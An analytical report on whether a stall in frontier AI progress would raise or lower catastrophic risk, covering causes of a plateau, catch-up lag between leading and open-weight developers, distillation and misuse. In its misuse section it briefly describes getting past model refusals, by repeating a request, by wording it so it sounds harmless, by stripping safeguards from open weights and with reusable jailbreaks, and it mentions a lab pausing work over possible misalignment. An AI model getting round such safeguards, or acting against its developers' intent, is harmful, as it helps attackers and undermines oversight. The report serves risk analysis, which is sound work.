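# Would a plateau in frontier AI capability raise or lower catastrophic risk?

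## What a frontier plateau is and what could cause one

In artificial intelligence, the frontier is the highest level of general capability that any model has reached at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. These models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write software, do research and operate a computer with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the strongest ones. A plateau, or stall, is a period of at least several months in which the frontier barely rises, whatever the cause.

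As of December 2026, frontier AI capability is rising fast, so a plateau is hypothetical. A plateau would lower catastrophic risk by giving safety researchers and governments more time, but it would also raise risk by letting weaker developers catch up and strong models spread to more people.

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or worse. The two main routes to it are misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, such as by designing a pathogen or shutting down a power grid. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Loss of control means AI systems pursuing aims their developers did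 not intend, without the developers being able to stop them. A plateau could affect these risks differently, because misuse depends heavily on how many people can access a capable model, while loss of control depends more on how capable the strongest systems are and how well their developers understand them.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model, and algorithmic efficiency is how much capability they get from a given amount of it. The lead is how many months the best developer is ahead of a follower at a given moment. The catch-up lag is the time between the first model reaching a capability and a follower matching it. If the leader reaches a capability in January and the follower reaches it in July, the lag is six months, even if the leader has not improved since January and the lead in July is zero.

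Followers can shorten the lag by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some publish the result as an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall such a model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring.

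### Four causes of a stall

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond human level, break the growth behind the frontier into three factors. Better chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Spending on chips has grown about 2.5 times a year. Algorithmic efficiency has improved at least threefold a year. The three multiply:

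1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

Effective compute therefore grows roughly tenfold every year. The frontier would stall only if that growth slowed or if more effective compute stopped producing more capability.

With a technical ceiling, developers keep building bigger models with better code, but the models stop getting more capable. This could happen because the "scaling laws" that relate compute to performance are, as the European think tank CFG points out, observations and not laws of nature. Genewein and colleagues think current methods could well reach their limits by the end of the decade. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists several possible obstacles, including limits of the present paradigm and diminishing returns to research. Developers would still get new chips, at least until investors lost patience.

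A shortage of chips, power or data instead limits the inputs to AI development. In November 2026, the panel of AI100, a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years, concluded that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that frontier compute cost too much, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the number of chips stopped growing, algorithmic gains alone would still triple effective compute each year, so a shortage looks at first more like a slowdown than a plateau.

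But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also require compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour, data and training compute. How much it limits progress is an open question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) estimates that AI assistance has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without compute limiting the gain. This is evidence against the strongest bottleneck views, though Davidson still thinks compute could become a constraint later.

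A collapse of funding would reduce the 2.5, which is the factor for growth in spending. If spending only stopped growing, the other two factors would still give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year, but a collapse would also cut salaries and experiments. The technology writer Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. If that is right, even level budgets would slow the frontier noticeably. There are some warning signs for funding. The AI100 panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way" and found no trace of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, although investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms. Investors' disappointment would affect the frontier only once developers could no longer pay for the next training run.

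Deliberate pacing means slowing capability progress by rule or agreement. The frontier may stand still under it, but this differs from an unchosen stall because developers could continue and have decided not to. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a version in *Perplexity and Intelligence* based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each developer would promise not to cross a given level until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a milestone.

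Such a rule stops only what it covers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes a warning from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that progress could continue in two ways. Laboratories would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error for rewards. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

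The four causes differ most in what continues during the plateau, as the table shows. The entries on safety budgets and followers are inferences from who pays for the work and who depends on the scarce input.

| Cause | What stops | Efficiency research | Chip building | Safety budgets | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical ceiling | Gains from larger training runs | Continues | Continues while investors stay patient | Hold while revenue holds | Keep climbing towards the ceiling |
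| Shortage of chips, power or data | Growth in the size of training runs | Continues, unless experiments lack compute | Slows if chips or power run short | Hold | Slow down too if the shortage is worldwide |
| Collapse of funding | New data centres and the costliest runs | Continues on less money | Falls | Shrink, since developers pay for much of the work | Slow down too, unless a state pays |
| Deliberate pacing | Whatever the rule covers | Continues, unless the rule covers it | Continues | Probably grow | Keep going if they are outside the agreement |

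Efficiency research continues in some form in every row of the table. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At that rate, the cost would fall sixteenfold over a two-year stall, and over six years a job that costs a billion dollars today would come to cost about a quarter of a million. The prices customers pay for a fixed level of performance have fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of five to thirteen a year depending on the estimate. During a plateau, then, the number of people who can afford to run a model as good as the best one would keep growing. A funding collapse would weaken this effect, because fewer people would work on efficiency and fewer new chips would come to market.

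### How fast the frontier is moving

The most striking recent evidence concerns pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. To measure loss, researchers take a text the model has not seen, note the probability *p* that it gave to each of the *N* tokens that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

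loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 (2022), and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed them two days later. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

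Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Capability still rose in those years before the bend because OpenAI was getting its gains elsewhere, so the loss alone would have wrongly suggested a plateau. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference that Lorica attributes largely to reinforcement learning. A plateau requires the frontier as a whole to stop rising, so one flat input is not enough.

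The significance of the bend itself is less clear. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not exclude. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot against training compute. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of stored-up research and spare chips at once. If so, the steep stretch is a one-off, and the slope should ease when the backlog runs out.

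Broader measures of capability also show no matching break. One possible reason is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which loss does not capture. METR's researchers proposed this on 5 December, according to Techkoll (2026) in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, and it is still a hypothesis. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that on one of the broader indices, OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's about doubled in late 2025. This reflects two companies each speeding up once, perhaps for the same reason, rather than the frontier as a whole speeding up twice.

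In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration in Google DeepMind's AI research. It also reported that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its speed if each advance is harder to find than the last.

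That leaves the AI100 panel as the main proponent of a ceiling, and its claim is narrower than the headline suggests. The panel thinks that adding more data and compute is nearing its limits, but it expects progress to continue through smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. OpenAI's figures, published twelve days later, count against even this narrower claim, because they show pretraining improving faster than before. Naam thinks the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, yet he still expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. The current dispute is over whether the frontier is rising steadily or accelerating.

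### The public frontier and the private one

All of this evidence depends on what developers choose to show. Customers see released models, and a developer can stop releasing without stopping work.

Something like a plateau seemed to occur in August 2026. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described a race that was "sort of paused". Anthropic and OpenAI had been holding models back, OpenAI said it was pausing development on some while it worked through possible misalignment, and the White House planned to vet frontier models before their wide release. It was hard for outsiders to tell why the race had slowed. The laboratories may have disliked what they were seeing, run short of compute, or been cutting costs before going public. By late November both companies were selling newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR's trend line for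 OpenAI's loss falls steeply through the months of the lull.

A stall at one company is even weaker evidence of a frontier plateau. That same August, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, as Sina Tech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?") (2026) recounts. By the end of November, Google had launched four Gemini 4 models.

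The gap between public and private models may widen. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models, and that some want the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The private models are already well ahead in some areas. Using a research model that Anthropic has not released, a mathematician at the company presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

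If developers kept their best systems in-house, the public would see a plateau while frontier capability kept improving. Unlike in a real plateau, followers would find it harder to catch up, because they could not query the best models to distil them. The risk of losing control would also keep growing, with fewer outsiders able to notice. A government that assumed it had extra time to prepare would be making a serious mistake.

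### What to compare a plateau with

Comparing a plateau with a world without AI overstates the plateau's danger, because it includes harms from models that already exist. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that current models strain existing defences even without further breakthroughs, and criminals and state-backed attackers are already using them. Those models would be available over the next few years whether or not progress stalled.

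A plateau's effect on risk is the difference between how the same years would go with a stall and with continued progress. Between 2027 and 2029, for example, more people would get hold of models as strong as today's best in either case, so that spread doesn't count for or against a plateau. With continued progress, defenders and the most capable attackers would also have much better tools by 2029, and the leading laboratories would be running systems that nobody has yet had to control. With a stall, everyone would have had two years to get used to roughly the same models.

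Measuring risk only up to a fixed date can make a plateau look safer than it is. If a plateau delays a danger from 2028 to 2030, a comparison that ends in 2029 leaves it out, even though the danger has only been postponed. The comparison therefore has to extend past the end of the plateau, into the period when progress resumes.

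## What a stall does to the leader's lead

If the leading developer stopped improving, its lead would shrink by a month for every month a follower kept its old pace. How soon the lead disappeared would depend on how far behind the follower was when the stall began and whether the stall also slowed the follower.

### Why a ceiling lets followers catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of how capabilities spread from the richest developers to everyone else. The performance *p* of an AI system depends on *i*, the money its developer invests in training compute:

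*p* = *f*(*i*)

Money buys computing operations, which produce performance. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the same investment produces more performance, so *f* rises from year to year.

More efficient AI training has an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the biggest budgets can reach capabilities that nobody has had before.

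While both effects operate, followers improve but stay behind. Suppose a large company is the first to train a model that can find security flaws in software. Later a mid-sized company can afford to do the same, and eventually an individual can, but by then the large company has a much better model. The newsletter Interconnects describes today's market similarly. The best closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open-weight models in "perpetual catch-up".

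Once the leader reaches a performance ceiling, better chips and algorithms no longer help it improve, but they still make it cheaper for everyone else to catch up. The ceiling can be technical, if a model has learned everything it can from its data. Pilz and colleagues point out that it can also be practical, if further gains have no use. For example, a voice-control program that needs to recognise only a few commands doesn't benefit from knowing rarer words. Steeply diminishing returns would have much the same effect as a hard ceiling.

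Some benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, have already reached a ceiling of this kind. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares an open-weight model by the Chinese company Z.ai with closed US models. On one set of advanced school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and the closed US models scored between 97.1 and 100, so the test could no longer measure a lead. But on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1. In a general plateau, followers would eventually close this gap too, even if no model scored near 100.

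Even if its rivals' models were equally good, a company with ten times their compute could still run about ten times as many copies of its model, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use this advantage for defence. Leaders might also keep their customers by building the model into products that are hard to switch away from.

### How long catching up takes

A small extension of this model gives the catch-up lag. Suppose that, for both leader and follower, algorithmic efficiency grows *g*-fold a year and physical compute grows *h*-fold a year. Effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency times physical compute, then grows *gh*-fold a year. Suppose also that capability depends only on effective compute, and that the follower always has 1/*k* as much of it as the leader.

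The leader reaches some capability today, with effective compute *E*. The follower has *E*/*k* today and will reach the same capability after *L* years, when its own effective compute has grown to *E*:

(*E*/*k*) × (*gh*)^*L* = *E*

Cancelling *E* and taking logarithms gives

*L* = ln *k* / ln(*gh*)

As an invented example, suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute (*k* = 10), and each year efficiency triples (*g* = 3) and compute quadruples (*h* = 4). Then *L* = ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

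Suppose the leader hits a ceiling on the day it reaches the capability. The follower still reaches it 11 months later, as it would have without the ceiling, but the leader has advanced no further. A stall therefore removes the leader's lead after *L*, but does not by itself bring any capability to followers sooner.

A stall can even make followers gain capabilities later. If it also ends the growth of compute, *h* falls to 1 and *L* becomes ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years, or about 25 months. Capabilities the leader had before the stall would also spread more slowly. In the example, a follower that was five months away from matching an older model would now need nearly a year.

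Without a ceiling, a shortage of compute would not remove the lead. Everyone, including the leader, would keep benefiting from better algorithms, so the leader would stay ten times ahead in effective compute. Its lead in months would grow, because the follower would need longer to make the same progress.

| Situation | Follower's effective compute | Catch-up lag | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
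| No stall | Grows 12-fold a year | 11 months | Stays at 11 months |
| Ceiling, compute still growing | Grows 12-fold a year | 11 months | Gone after 11 months |
| Ceiling, compute flat | Grows 3-fold a year | 25 months | Gone after 25 months |
| No ceiling, compute flat | Grows 3-fold a year | 25 months | Grows to 25 months |
| No ceiling, compute and efficiency both flat | Does not grow | Infinite | Never closes |

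Real figures give a similar lag. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so *k* is about 7. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so if efficiency still triples each year, *L* is about 12 months. The compute gap between individual companies can be larger. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A tenfold gap gives a lag of about 14 months.

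Chinese developers should therefore be a year or more behind. By most measurements they are much closer than that.

### How far behind followers are now

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, a catch-up lag of 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December the lead was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model.

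The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. Among earlier open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 71 days to match a closed model, DeepSeek-R1 took 130 and Kimi K3 took 95. Moonshot caught up a little earlier than these dates suggest, since it was already selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Epoch AI found that the frontier's average lead over open-weight models was four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. It used its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Chinese models, open and closed, have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, according to an Epoch AI headline that gmays shared as *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*. The average lag for open-weight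 models may be shorter because some of the best ones in those years, such as Llama, were American.

Researchers have measured hacking ability separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from the six to ten months the institute measured in 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities.

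These figures are hard to compare because they come from different models tested at different times. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, is a useful check because several groups tested it. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that tracks the gap on an Artificial Analysis index, rates it as equal to a closed model only 3.4 months older. Other tests matched it with models up to seven months older.

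| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Release of that model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, by AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks, by CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall capability, by CAISI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 months |
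| Simulated attacks on whole networks, by AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 7 months |

Much of the difference comes from the type of task. Each of AISI's short tasks tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. In its network simulations, a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One simulation has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Relative to closed models, GLM-5.2 did worse on the simulations than on the short tasks, though AISI has fewer simulations and treats their results as weaker evidence. AISI also could not tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

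Public benchmarks overstate the capability of open-weight models especially. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. One plausible reason is that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to tests they can see. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI tested it on software problems that had never been public and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The gap on private benchmarks is probably closer to how far these models lag on new work.

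It also matters when the lag is measured, because the frontier sometimes jumps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI's July figures compare GLM-5.2 with models from before that jump, and AISI warns that they do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the newer ones. Counted back from October, when Barry measured it, the lag starts at about the time of the jump. In a joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

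Developers can also hold back a particular skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before publishing the weights. This could make the cyber lag longer than the general lag in future, but it cannot explain the October cyber figure, which is a week older than the model.

The measured gap also depends on the statistical rule for a "match". Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. It counts an open-weight model as matching an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. If the rule required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the gap would be six months instead of four. These measurements all exclude models that the leading laboratories have not released.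 If a laboratory has had a better model in-house for three months, the true lag is three months longer than the public one.

A plateau would make some of these figures misleading. Raschka measures the lag from the first day a closed model reached a given score. If the frontier stood still for a year and an open-weight model then matched it, his method would give a lag of 12 months even though the lead was gone. Epoch AI measures from the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one, so it would correctly report zero. Anyone using "months behind" to judge whether a stall had closed the gap would need to know which method produced the figure.

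### How much distillation explains

Followers seem to be getting more out of their compute than the formula predicts. With efficiency tripling and compute growing 2.5-fold each year, a four-month lag corresponds to only about a twofold gap in effective compute. If the real gap is tenfold, followers are making up an unexplained factor of five. On the private benchmarks, where the lag is about nine months, the unexplained factor is closer to two.

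Distillation is the main suspected way that followers keep up with the leader, because it saves them much of the trial and error needed to find good answers. Epoch AI cites an experiment that trained smaller models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a competition mathematics test. A smaller model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude.

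Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" but does not close it. If so, distillation could account for most of the factor of five and easily for the factor of two. But the evidence is thin. The estimated savings vary enormously between benchmarks, and distilled models are especially likely to do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. Reasoning models also need their own reinforcement learning, so a follower cannot get everything by copying answers.

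The same question is behind a dispute between American and Chinese developers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

The autumn of 2026 was something like a natural experiment. American developers tightened their defences against distillation, and for more than two months no Chinese company released a flagship model that drew much attention. Many observers took this as proof that Chinese companies had depended on copying. Then Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. The commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("Two quiet months for Chinese models: has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), calls it the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. He also reports Moonshot's claim that the previous model, K3, improved because of original changes to the architecture.

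K3.1 Pro is weak evidence against the strongest version of the accusation. According to Maier, it is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot could have made that improvement with data it gathered before the defences were in place, and two months is too short to show what a lasting block would do. The quiet months prove little either, because Chinese companies were still releasing models, only smaller and cheaper ones.

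Followers also learn in ways that no defence against distillation would stop. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. Knowing that something is possible is often enough to make others try seriously to do it. Chinese companies may also be helping each other. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an account from people in the field that DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others close the rest of the gap with their own further training. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with DeepSeek's practice of publishing its weights.

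Distillation is probably the largest single reason why followers are closer to the leader than you would expect from their compute. This matters for a stall because distillation, unlike buying chips, depends on the leader.

### How a stall would change the pace

While the frontier is moving, anything a follower copies is out of date by the time the copy is ready. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that instantly understood a rival's new model would need perhaps three months to train its own. In a stall, the copy would still be as good as the best model available. Theft would also become more attractive, because stolen model weights would not go out of date. They give the thief the capability at once, however little compute it has for training. Pilz and colleagues mention competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

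However, distillation would help less as the follower's model approached the leader's. The follower's model would have less left to learn, and no newer model would come along to learn from next. The follower would have to close the remaining gap with its own research and reinforcement learning. Leaders could also limit access to their best models, and might be more willing to do so if those models were the last big advance for some time.

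In a stall, the leaders themselves would probably turn to efficiency, since making models cheaper would be one of the few ways left to compete. If their methods spread, *g* would rise for everyone. In the invented example, raising *g* from 3 to 4 shortens the lag from 11 months to 10 when compute is growing, and from 25 months to 20 when it is not.

Those methods might not spread, though. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now reach followers mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and researchers who change jobs. If secrecy held the followers' efficiency growth to a doubling each year (*g* = 2), the lag in the example would be 13 months if compute kept growing and 40 months if it did not. Secrecy therefore protects a lead best when followers cannot compensate by buying more chips.

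Staff movements currently favour the leaders. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A funding collapse could reverse this, because laid-off researchers would take what they know to whoever was still hiring.

A funding collapse could slow the followers as much as the leader or more, because investors who had lost faith in OpenAI would be unlikely to keep funding its smaller imitators. A state that wanted to catch up could keep spending, which is one reason the gap between countries might close even if the gap between companies did not. But a stall would also stop leaders from pulling further ahead by outspending everyone else. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors have historically raised their spending much faster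 than others, which increases *k* and so lengthens the lag.

A company that catches up to the frontier might not release its model's weights. Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, and Meta has gone back and forth.

The lead would probably disappear fastest if the leading developers paused and others did not. The followers would still have growing compute and better algorithms, and they could distil the best models unless the leaders withdrew them. At the followers' present pace, a lead over the best open-weight models would last about three to seven months by most measures, or eight to ten by the private benchmarks. A worldwide chip shortage could extend the same lead to well over a year.

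## Whether misuse risk rises as capable models spread

If frontier capability stalled, trailing developers would match today's best models within roughly three to ten months, and some of them would publish the weights. Many more people could then run a frontier model, including a few who want to do serious harm. The added catastrophic risk depends on what the models can do and on what defenders do in the meantime.

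### How spread creates risk

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, fix broken safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses all of these controls once it publishes the weights.

The remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can train that out. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call this trivial. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, already hosts thousands of versions whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Often an attacker doesn't even need to modify the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times.

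Some developers release models without safeguards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the French company Mistral has done this with some of its model weights so that users can build their own moderation. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will release a dangerous model without safeguards. The number of developers can grow quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. Models can also spread without their developer's consent. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers.

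More holders also mean more chances that one of them is dangerous. Suppose that each of *n* holders has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that what one holder does has no bearing on the others. The chance that nobody causes one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent with 10 holders, 9.5 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000.

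Real holders' chances of success are correlated, because they would be using much the same model against the same defences. If the model isn't good enough for the attack, they all fail. Suppose there is an even chance that it is good enough, and that *p* is 0.2 per cent if it is and zero if it isn't. The average *p* is still 0.1 per cent, but the risk from 1,000 holders is now 43 per cent instead of 63, and it can never pass 50 per cent however many people download the model. Imitation doesn't change the chance of a first successful attack, but others would learn from it that the attack is possible, so a second would be more likely than the formula implies.

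The number of downloads is a poor measure of the danger, because almost nobody wants to commit mass murder, and one group that does is more dangerous than ten thousand hobbyists. The danger depends more on how soon a model reaches the few people with that motive, and on whether they could have got the same help elsewhere.

Each holder can also try repeatedly, and open-weight models make each attempt cheap. A long attack on one of AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. These runs aren't independent either, because V4-Pro is weaker at hacking than Opus, and if all 70 get stuck at the same step, they achieve no more than one run would.

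### What GLM-5.2 refuses

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

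GLM-5.2 has some safeguards. When CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, it refused most of them, even when the testers used published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards). But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. The most likely explanation is that its refusals depend much more on how a request sounds than on what the answer could be used for. If so, someone who wants to break into a hospital's network could avoid a refusal by not mentioning the hospital.

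Closed models can be jailbroken too. The research group Far.ai tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found hundreds of jailbreaks that each work on many different requests, The Next Web reports. But xAI and Google can block a jailbreak once they learn of it, while Z.ai can't fix a copy of its model on someone else's computer.

Z.ai was more careful with its next model. It had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, and at first it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks. That is long enough to fix a few urgent flaws but far too short to rebuild a hospital's network. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making staged release the norm, with each step towards openness tied to demonstrated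 safety. But a single developer who skips the stages can defeat the scheme, and a plateau would bring more developers to the capability level at which skipping them matters.

### What attackers did in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers take software that security professionals wrote for authorised tests and run it with cheap open-weight models or with access from illegal resellers. The combination searches exhaustively, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run at scale. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

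Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Observers suspect AI in many of these cases but not all, so it may not account for the whole increase.

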